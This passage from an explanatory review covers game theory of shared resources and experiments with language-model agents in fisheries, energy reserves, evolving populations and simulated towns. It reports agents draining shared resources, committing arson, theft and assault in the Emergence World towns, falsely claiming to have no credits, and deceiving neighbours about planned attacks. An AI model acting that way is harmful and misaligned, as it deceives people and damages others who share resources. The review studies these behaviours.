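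If the agents take the full 10 units and a bad season pushes the stock below 50, it never recovers unless they cut back. If they take only 2 each, the stock settles at about 72 and can recover from any level above about 28.

### Open access and the tragedy of the commons

A resource is under open access when nobody owns or regulates it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the economic argument about such resources to H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that competing users of an open-access fishery destroy the whole surplus it could have given them.

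Suppose a fish sells for $1 and costs $20/S to catch, where S is the stock, since scarce fish are harder to find. *Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson, 1997) uses a cost rule of this form. In the example above, a single owner who weighted all rounds equally would keep the stock at 60, catch 9.6 fish a round and make a profit of $6.40. Under open access, new users arrive as long as they can make a profit, which drives the stock down to 20. The catch is then 6.4 fish, which sell for $6.40 and cost $6.40 to catch, so nobody makes a profit. Only the rising cost of catching fish keeps the stock from falling further. A software agent that draws on a stock by sending a request may have almost no such cost.

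Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", using the example of herders on a shared pasture. A herder who adds a sheep gets the entire gain, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Understanding this doesn't help a single herder much, because one who holds back gives up the gain and still suffers from the others' overgrazing.

### When self-interest is enough

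Hardin's herders ignore their own later grazing. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two users who look ahead. Each knows that the next period's stock depends on what both leave, and each maximizes its own payoffs over time.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, solve this game step by step. Whatever the two agents leave grows to that amount raised to the power α, a number between 0 and 1, with the stock measured so that its natural level is 1. An agent's payoff is the logarithm of its catch. Let d be the discount factor and λ the share of the stock that each agent takes, so that 1 − 2λ stays in the water. The solutions are:

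- If the two act as one owner: 1 − 2λ = αd
- If each acts for itself: 1 − 2λ = αd(1 − λ)

The extra factor, 1 − λ, appears because the rival will take a share λ of anything an agent saves, which reduces the benefit of saving. With α = 0.5 and d = 0.9, joint owners take 55% of the stock each round, and it settles at 45% of its natural level. Rivals take 71% and the stock settles at 29%, so they waste a good deal without exhausting it.

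If the stock instead grows by a constant percentage, say 15% a round, its survival depends on how patient the agents are. Joint owners with a discount factor of 0.9 leave 90% of the stock each round, so it grows by a net 3.5%. Equally patient rivals leave only 82%, and the stock shrinks by 6% a round until almost nothing remains. But rivals with a discount factor of 0.98 leave 96%, and the stock grows by 10% a round. Two selfish agents preserve this stock without any agreement if their discount factor is above about 0.93.

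Agents can do better still if they remember each other's past harvests. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added threats to Levhari and Mirman's model. Both agents keep to smaller harvests, but if one takes more, both go back to harvesting as rivals. Hannesson calculated that, for a logistic stock with a growth rate of 20% and low harvesting costs, such a threat can sustain cooperation among up to 2 users at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Cooperation fails in larger groups because a defector keeps its whole one-off gain but shares the later loss with everyone else.

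Differences between users make cooperation harder. If one user has lower costs than the rest, the largest group that can cooperate soon shrinks to little more than two. That user can keep fishing after the stock falls too low for the others to make a profit, and it gets all of that extra catch.

Amir and Nannerup also found that less information can help. If both agents must commit at the start to a complete harvest plan, and can't react to changes in the stock, they reach the same outcome as joint owners would. Because the plans are fixed, neither agent takes more when the other leaves more. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could require such plans. The result fails, though, if chance affects regrowth or if one user's catch lowers the price the others get.

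### Trained agents that emptied the orchard

None of these models explains how agents would discover a sustainable strategy. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents look for one by trial and error. They collect apples in a grid world similar to Gathering. An apple's chance of growing back in each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch stripped of all its apples stays bare until the game restarts, which happens every 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps.

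A single agent on its own small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games, the agents were too clumsy to do much damage. Apples stayed plentiful and harvests were good.
2. Then they became efficient collectors and stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
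3. After about 1,500 games they began to use the beam, first when apples were scarce and later in times of plenty. Harvests recovered to slightly above their original level.

The apples recovered because a beam had removed some of the agents, leaving fewer to harvest at any moment, and not because the agents held back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended.

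In another version, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the remaining map. This fits the theory, since an agent that can exclude others gets the full benefit of what it leaves to grow. Exclusion also made the agents' rewards unequal. When every agent had a beam and each walled region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time.

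### Five fishers who can talk

Language-model agents, unlike these trained agents, can try to agree on a limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do, using a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the population collapses for good. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same numbers.

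| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Several of the weaker models took all 100 tons in the first month. That gave each agent 20 tons, compared with 120 over a year of sustainable fishing.

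Conversation helped groups avoid exhausting the resource. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. When asked on their own how much to take, none of the models chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, so the successful groups seem to have found their limit by discussing it. Models that were better at working out the limit and predicting what others would take also lasted longer. We can't tell from this correlation which skill mattered, because models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on all of them.

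The agreements were fragile. In one test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Piatti and colleagues also tried adding a sentence based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It told each agent that if everyone took more than a specific amount, the stock would shrink next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence gave agents the exact limit as well as the moral idea. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested the two separately and found that most of the improvement came from the number. They also found that newer small models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, could sustain the lake. van Erven, Zafeirakis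 and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, had already reported that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size, and that older models gained most from an explicit limit. Many of the failures in 2024 therefore seem to have happened because agents didn't work out how much they could take without depleting the lake.

Newer models still struggle when fish are scarce. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight models from four companies. Each agent needed seven fish a round to stay in the game. With ample regrowth, and before Rehm let the agents write laws, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. When the lake's capacity shrank so that total supply just matched total need, that figure was 20%, and all five agents survived in only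 5% of runs. To succeed in that version, agents had to save fish before the shortage, with none to spare for mistakes.

### Four copies and an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for the point at which such groups begin to fail when the agents cannot talk to each other. Four copies of one model each manage a site that generates electricity by day and uses it at night. A site has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can switch off. After storing its own surplus, each site is normally 2.75 kWh short, so the group is short 11 kWh.

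A shared reserve can cover this shortfall. It holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 kWh and regrows logistically. Each round, an agent decides how much surplus to store, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request at night and how much demand to switch off. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, each agent gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use also reduces the reserve's capacity. The agents see the reserve's current state, but they don't see each other's past choices or know that the run will last 24 rounds.

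The main comparison changed only the growth rate, so that the group's 11 kWh came to 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of peak regrowth. Each model played ten runs at each setting. The table shows the reserve gap, how far the reserve was below the level of fastest regrowth, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% |
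|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Social planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The last three rows are calculations. The social planner picks one policy for all four sites to get the best result for the group. Under open access, each site's policy is the best one for that site, given the other sites' policies.

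All three models drained the reserve once demand exceeded peak regrowth. At the 120% setting, it was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs, on average by round 14 with Grok and round 20 with GPT. The agents made more than 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run. They could have avoided this by each giving up roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night, which would have kept the reserve at its most productive level. Once the reserve was empty, each had to buy the full 2.75 kWh or do without it.

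Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve, while those at 0.90 would have drained it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but giving too little weight to later rounds would. They caution that this describes the path of the reserve and doesn't measure any discount factor inside the models. Limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same path.

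### Are the agents impatient?

An extra condition in the same experiment is evidence against the agents having a fixed degree of impatience. The reserve regrew quickly, but demand was also higher, so the group again needed 120% of peak regrowth. With a discount factor of 0.90, which fits the main runs, selfish agents would have had a reserve gap of only 0.193. The actual gaps were 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok, so a much lower discount factor would be needed to explain them.

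A very simple rule fits Grok's behavior better: store all the surplus, request everything still missing and save nothing. Putting that rule into the experiment's equations gives gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58 in the two main shortage settings and 0.72 with fast regrowth, almost exactly Grok's results. The rule also gives a gap of zero at the 80% and 100% settings, so Grok's good record there isn't evidence of restraint. An agent that didn't care about later rounds would follow this rule, but so would one that met its demand each night without ever considering the reserve. GPT and Gemini held back somewhat, though not enough.

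Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the failures of all three models. The sum is easy, since four sites that each need 2.75 kWh will use 11 kWh, and at the 120% setting the first-round prompt gave the expected inflow as 9.17 kWh. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated this setting with more reasoning effort, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but the gaps for GPT and Grok didn't shrink. Too little reasoning therefore probably explains much of Gemini's failure.

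Lack of coordination doesn't explain much either. Even if three agents took all they needed, the fourth could have saved the reserve by cutting about 2 of its 3 flexible kilowatt-hours. Each agent would prefer that another make the cut, as in the game of Chicken.

Missing information is a more serious problem for the interpretation that the agents were impatient. According to their prompt, the reserve gets more inflow when it has room and none when it is full. Under logistic growth, this is true only above half capacity. Below that, inflow falls as the reserve empties, but the prompt omitted this, so an agent could reasonably have expected an emptier reserve to refill faster. The agents saw each round's expected inflow but no earlier figures, so they couldn't see it decline. The prompt did include a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity. However, the calculated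 planner and open-access agents had the complete rule, so the comparison doesn't separate patience from knowledge.

Evidence from other games suggests that such knowledge matters. In GovSim, stating the limit helped more than stating the moral principle. Bhandary and colleagues falsely told their agents that a shared natural resource could regenerate, and the agents depleted it less when they could also see how much was left. Adding one sentence to the energy prompt about regrowth below half capacity would be an easy way to test this.

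The wording of the objective may also have led the agents to deplete the reserve. Each agent was instructed to keep its essential demand served every round and to limit both grid purchases and switching off. This discouraged switching off demand, which is the most direct way to spare the reserve. The prompt also left out that the calculations counted switching off as half as bad as buying from the grid. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used only this prompt. A different objective might well have changed how much of the reserve remained, since in Rehm's fishery a single sentence of framing moved agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

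## Which kinds of agent win out in a mixed population?

The four sites that drained the energy reserve were all copies of the same model with the same instructions. Real users choose among models and write their own instructions, and they may switch if someone else's assistant does better. If enough of them switch, a kind of agent that started out rare can become the norm.

Evolutionary game theory studies which agents win out in a mixed population by assuming that agents follow fixed strategies and that strategies which earn more become more common. Nobody has to reason about the game for this to happen, because successful animals leave more offspring and users copy successful assistants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* distinguishes two approaches. One defines which strategies are stable without describing how a population changes, and the other specifies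 a rule for change and works out its effects. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) takes the first approach, defining an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population uses it.

### Hawks and doves

Fights between animals of the same species seldom cause serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as good for the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and simulations to show that it also benefits the individual animal.

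The Hawk–Dove game reduces the argument to two strategies. Two agents meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs C. A dove shares with another dove and retreats from a hawk. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives these payoffs:

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove gets | 0 | V/2 |

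Let p be the share of hawks in the population. The average payoffs are:

- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the doves' average payoff from the hawks' leaves (V − pC)/2, so hawks do better than doves when p is below V/C and worse when it is above. If V is less than C, copying pushes the share of hawks towards V/C from either side. With V = 50 and C = 100, when 10% of the population are hawks, hawks average 42.5 and doves 22.5, so hawks spread. At 80% hawks, the averages are −10 and 5, so hawks decline. The two strategies earn the same at 50%.

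The game is Chicken when V is less than C and a Prisoner's Dilemma when V is greater than C. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hawks do better than doves whatever their share of the population, so the doves disappear.

The table shows what a more valuable prize does if C stays at 100.

| Value of the prize | Share of hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff | Average payoff if all were doves |
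|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 8 | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 80 | 80% | 64% | 8 | 40 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| 120 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 60 |

The average payoff rises with the value of the prize until the prize is worth half the cost of injury. Beyond that point, the extra fighting destroys more than the larger prize adds, so agents competing for a prize of 80 do no better than agents competing for 20. A shortage that makes each unit more valuable would produce more fighters, as it produced more arming in the models of conflict. A lower cost of injury would also produce more fighters. If a software agent could restore itself from a backup and C fell to 60, a prize of 50 would support 83% hawks instead of 50%.

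Agents can avoid this waste if they differ in some way that both can see. Suppose each agent fights if it reached the resource first and retreats if it came second, a strategy biologists call "bourgeois". With V = 50 and C = 100, every agent averages 25, twice what the mix of hawks and doves gives. An agent that always fought, or one that never did, would average only 12.5 in this population. The order of arrival only has to distinguish the two agents, so the strategy works even if arriving first doesn't make an agent stronger. Having different numbers in their prompts helped some models spread their jobs over two servers in much the same way.

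### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues studied copying among users of three small commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models wrote strategies, first in words and then as code, for three social dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, an agent keeps one unit per round or contributes it. The program doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group. Each agent gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
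- In the collective risk game, every agent receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes. An agent that doesn't contribute also keeps its own unit.
- The common pool game is the forest described at the start, where agents harvest with restraint or intensively. It has 4 units of wood per agent.

Agents learned how many others cooperated in each round but not which ones. Half the prompts specified a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half specified a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

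The same instruction produced different strategies from different models. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible opponent histories in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, collective strategies from Claude and GPT contributed 68% and 67% of the time, but Gemini's contributed only 39%. Gemini's collective strategies behaved most like a rule that contributes only if all three opponents contributed in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that requires only one opponent to have done so. The selfish strategies contributed between 8% and 14% of the time.

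### How each model does in its own company

Willis and colleagues next formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents from one model's strategies, with every possible mix of collective and selfish strategies. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest total payoff the game allows) to 100% (the highest).

In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT once the share of collective agents fell to about 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when all their members were selfish, apparently because its selfish strategies were more likely to cooperate in the first round, which gave the others something to reciprocate. All-selfish GPT groups came close to the lowest possible welfare. A typical selfish GPT strategy defects in the first round, and it stops cooperating permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of its opponents cooperated. A group of copies of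 this strategy would never cooperate, even though it includes a rule for rewarding cooperation.

Gemini's advantage didn't extend to large groups in the common pool game. Its groups of four did well with any mix, but in groups of 64 even an all-collective group reached only 50% of the scale. Collective groups from Claude and GPT did well at every size. A developer who tested only small groups could easily have picked Gemini as the safest model for sharing a resource. In the collective risk game, all three models did best when about half of the strategies were collective, since contributions beyond the threshold are wasted. Claude needed about 40% collective strategies for high welfare, GPT 45% and Gemini 50%.

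### What spreads when users copy each other

For the copying experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' assistants play four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and β, which sets how strongly success affects copying, is 1 in the main experiment. A user therefore copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible advantage only 73% of the time. But small differences add up over the 2,000 generations of each run. Users can see how well an assistant did but not its code, so a user who switches gets a new strategy from the matching set. In each generation, a user's model also has a 0.25% chance of changing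 at random, and so does the attitude.

The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Most common kind, groups of 4 | Gemini, selfish (27%) | GPT, selfish (38%) | Gemini, collective (43%) |
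| Most common kind, groups of 64 | GPT, selfish (65%) | GPT, selfish (80%) | Claude, selfish (38%) |

Selfish users took over in all three games when groups were large. In the public goods game, the welfare figure is the share of possible contributions that agents made, so 4% means they contributed almost nothing. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better. A group of 64 in which nobody contributed would score 24%, because the worst outcome on this scale is falling one contribution short of the threshold.

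GPT's selfish strategies spread furthest in two of the three games, although they did very badly against each other. Users copied these strategies because they earned more than their neighbours, but as they spread, fewer cooperators were left to exploit. A model's popularity among users who copy success is therefore poor evidence that a population using it will do well.

In the common pool game with groups of four, the choice of model mattered more than whether its attitude was collective or selfish. Gemini ended up with 84% of users, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and welfare was still 91%.

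### Why large groups reward selfishness

In all three games, one agent's choice matters less in a larger group. The figures below follow from the games' rules.

| Effect of one agent's choice | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: amount a contributor gets back from its own unit | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Collective risk: chance that one contribution decides the outcome, if the others each contribute half the time | 37.5% | 10% |
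| Common pool: fall in the next round's stock if one agent harvests a full forest intensively | 16% | 0.8% |

In the collective risk game, a contribution costs 1 and gains 2 if it decides the outcome. The average gain is therefore 0.75 in a group of four and 0.2 in a group of 64. Both are less than the cost, which may be why collective users did poorly in this game at both sizes.

Willis and colleagues think cooperation survived in small groups mainly through group selection. Some groups consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and their success attracts imitators. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, and practically no groups of 64 are.

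Chance grouping can't be the whole explanation, though. In the public goods game, collective and selfish agents play with others from the same population, so on average both meet equally generous strategies. If those strategies didn't depend on what others did, a selfish agent in a group of four would earn half a unit more per round than a contributor. Willis and colleagues also raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out lucky groupings, and the results hardly changed.

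Strategies that respond to others probably matter more. Suppose three agents in a group of four contribute as long as all their opponents did so in the previous round. If the fourth always contributes, it earns 40 over 20 rounds. If it never does, it earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 21.5 in total. This rule is too strict for a large group. If every agent contributes 95% of the time, all of an agent's opponents contribute in 86% of rounds in a group of four but in only 4% of rounds in a group of 64. Under a more lenient rule, agents keep contributing after occasional lapses, but free-riders go unpunished. A lone free-rider among 63 contributors gets 2.97 per round, while each contributor gets just under 2.

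Real assistants may not drift to selfishness in this way, because the simulation is much simpler than a real market. Its users have no brand loyalty, switch freely and care only about payoffs. Their assistants can't talk, recognize each other or revise a failing strategy. Within those limits the result is fairly robust. When Willis and colleagues made copying four times more or less sensitive to success, large groups still had the greater risk of low welfare.

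### Five towns of ten agents

A mixed population can also change the behaviour of agents that never switch models. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a company blog post from May 2026, describes five simulated towns with ten language-model agents each. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) give further details in a paper also called *Emergence World*.

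An agent in these towns constantly loses energy, dies when it has none left, and must spend credits to recharge. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal up to ten at a time. Agents can punch each other, set buildings on fire, and vote to remove a member of the town.

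| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

A town's level of crime didn't predict whether its agents survived. Gemini's town had the most crimes and no deaths. The GPT-5 mini agents were almost entirely peaceful, but they didn't do what they needed to stay alive, and all of them died within seven days. Grok's town lasted about four days.

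Crime in the mixed town levelled off at the same time as seven agents died. Emergence AI took the levelling off as a sign that a mixture of models may limit escalation, but there were also fewer agents left to commit crimes. The two Claude agents seem to have been among the three survivors, because they signed a letter welcoming a planned newcomer after most of the others had died.

### Did the Claude agents learn bad conduct from others?

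Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but one of the two in the mixed town did. Emergence AI concluded that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The log that Akkil and colleagues published supports a narrower reading. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and had set fire to the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. Kade committed no other offences in 4,122 actions.

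This looks more like retaliation than a new norm, since Kade's only target was the agent that had attacked it. No agent committed arson or theft in the all-Claude town, so there was no chance to observe how Claude agents respond to an attack there. Adding one scripted arsonist to that town would test this directly, and the platform already lets researchers simulate a rogue agent.

The other models' offence rates also differed between their own towns and the mixed town. The share of actions that were offences fell from 4.6% to 0.4% for Grok agents and from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents. It rose from 0.4% to 0.5% for GPT-5 mini and from zero to 0.04% for Claude. If every model had kept its rate from its own town, the mixed town would have had roughly 385 offences instead of the 237 that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. On this measure, mixing the models reduced offences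 overall, although it led one peaceful agent to offend.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. This is plausible because two Gemini agents committed 91% of the offences, while the other eight agents together committed only 21. In Grok's own town, long chains of punches, threats and thefts began on the first day. The three Grok agents in the mixed town lived among seven others, so they may simply have had fewer neighbours who hit back.

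Counting only violent and property crimes makes Claude's town look better than it was. Akkil and colleagues also checked agents' statements against the record of credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. A plea sent to five neighbours counted as five cases, so there were far fewer separate incidents. The researchers confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents in the mixed town.

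### How far to trust the towns

The figures come from one representative run per town. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the general pattern held while the numbers varied, but it doesn't appear to have published results from later experiments. Some of the numbers conflict. The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

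The designers gave the agents ready-made tools for harmful acts, and the prompts partly encouraged their use. Agents read that violence and theft were illegal, but also that punching or intimidating others could raise their influence. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Every town had the same tools and roles, so these can't explain why Claude's town had no crimes and Gemini's had 683. But they make the totals a poor guide to how often such agents would offend elsewhere. In the mixed town, each role belonged to only one model, so it is hard to separate a model's effect from its role's.

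According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the long running time, which they say let agents develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit Grok's town, where five agents had committed offences by the end of the first day.

Emergence AI also concluded that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, in which software checks each action against proven rules. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since AI Engineer's *Emergence*, a profile of the company, describes a formally verified control layer as part of its technology. The study didn't compare towns with and without such a layer, though a rule that blocked the arson tool would have prevented the fires. Changing only the model took the number of crimes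 from none to hundreds.

### When variety stabilizes a population

A mixture lasts when each kind of agent does well while it is rare. If V is less than C, a few hawks do well among doves and a few doves do well among hawks, so neither can take over. Something similar happened in the bar problem, where a forecasting rule became less accurate as more agents used it. A stable mixture can still be wasteful, as it is when 80% of the agents are hawks.

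If selfish agents earn more than their neighbours whether they are rare or common, the mixture won't last. The large public goods groups came close to this. A few selfish users were enough to start the change, and more variety in the starting population wouldn't have prevented it. An operator could test for this by placing a few agents of a suspect kind among many others, and then a few of the others among many of the suspect kind. If the suspect kind earns more both times, copying will tend to spread it.

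In a third case, neither kind does well when rare. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, cooperators earn more than defectors only if they are more than half of the population. Copying then spreads whichever conduct starts in the majority, so adding defectors to a cooperative population does no lasting harm until they reach one half.

Bad conduct can also spread without agents copying each other, when victims retaliate and their targets strike back. A mixed population can contain this if enough of its members don't retaliate. In the mixed town, most agents rarely committed offences even while two neighbours burned buildings, and the single recorded case of a Claude agent striking back ended after three acts.

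## What keeps cooperation going?

Selfish strategies spread through Willis and colleagues' large groups, where agents couldn't punish a particular defector or sign agreements. Game theorists have studied many mechanisms that make such punishment or agreements possible. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them by having six language models play four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points. Without any mechanism, the models averaged 7% on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

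### Repeated play

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. Each follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round. As before, *T*, *R* and *P* are the payoffs for defecting alone, joint cooperation and joint defection, and d is the discount factor.

An agent that always cooperates gets *R* in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. An agent that defects gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

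R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and therefore

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Suppose mutual cooperation gives an agent 3 each round, while defecting gives it 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because both sides defect from then on. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if the discount factor is at least 2/4 = 0.5. At 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

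As in bargaining, the risk of dying before the next round lowers the effective discount factor, and scarcity can raise that risk. Suppose both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 when survival is certain, but a shortage gives each a 30% risk of dying before the next round. Both survive with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.49, or about 0.44. Grim trigger can no longer sustain cooperation, although the agents are as patient as before. With a 10% risk each, the effective discount factor would be about 0.73 and cooperation would hold.

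A shortage can also help cooperation by making its breakdown more harmful to the agents. If joint defection now ruins the resource, so that *P* falls from 1 to 0.2, the required discount factor drops to 0.42 and the two endangered agents can cooperate after all.

In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. By the formula above, sustaining cooperation in the most demanding of their four games requires a chance of at least 62.5%. Repetition raised the average score from 7% to 59%. They also tried chances between 70% and 90% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the models' behaviour hardly changed, which is consistent with the theory because their version of that game requires only 50%. A run at 30% would have better tested whether the models weigh the future at all.

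Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Constant defection remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, and under grim trigger a single mistake ends cooperation for good. In the repeated public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before they had seen any other agent defect.

### Reputation and talk

If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so other agents have to punish it. To do that, they need to see each other's records. But an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat then has a defection on its own record, and a stranger can't tell whether that agent is a cheat or was punishing one. In theory, a fuller record solves this problem by also showing how each agent's past partners had behaved.

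Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of record. Groups scored 32% when agents saw only their partner's own record and 23% when they saw the fuller one, a difference that could be noise. The models punished readily, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they were bad at rewarding cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

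Messages can help agents that need to work out what to do, as when the groups in GovSim used discussion to reach a sustainable catch. They help less when an agent can gain by deceiving the others. In Bhandary and colleagues' game of industry and armies, agents misled their neighbours about planned attacks even without permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffs and diversions, and had less effect on outright betrayal. Agents depleted the shared resource less when they had a record of how well each neighbour's actions had matched its past announcements. They also lied less when they could see how much of the resource was left.

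### Monitoring and punishment

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the features shared by communities that had avoided Hardin's tragedy of the commons, some of them for centuries. These communities had clear limits on who could use the resource, and rules suited to local conditions that the users themselves could change. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes easily. Outside authorities left the users free to organize, and large systems had several layers of management.

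One of Ostrom's cases was the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey. Every September the fishers drew lots for fishing spots, and then each moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. A fisher due at a good spot had a strong reason to go there and would notice an intruder, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

An agent that punishes a free-rider usually bears the whole expense, while everyone gains from the free-rider's better conduct, so each agent would rather leave the job to another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tests whether language models will punish anyway. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game in which each received 20 tokens per round and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend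 on punishments and rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one.

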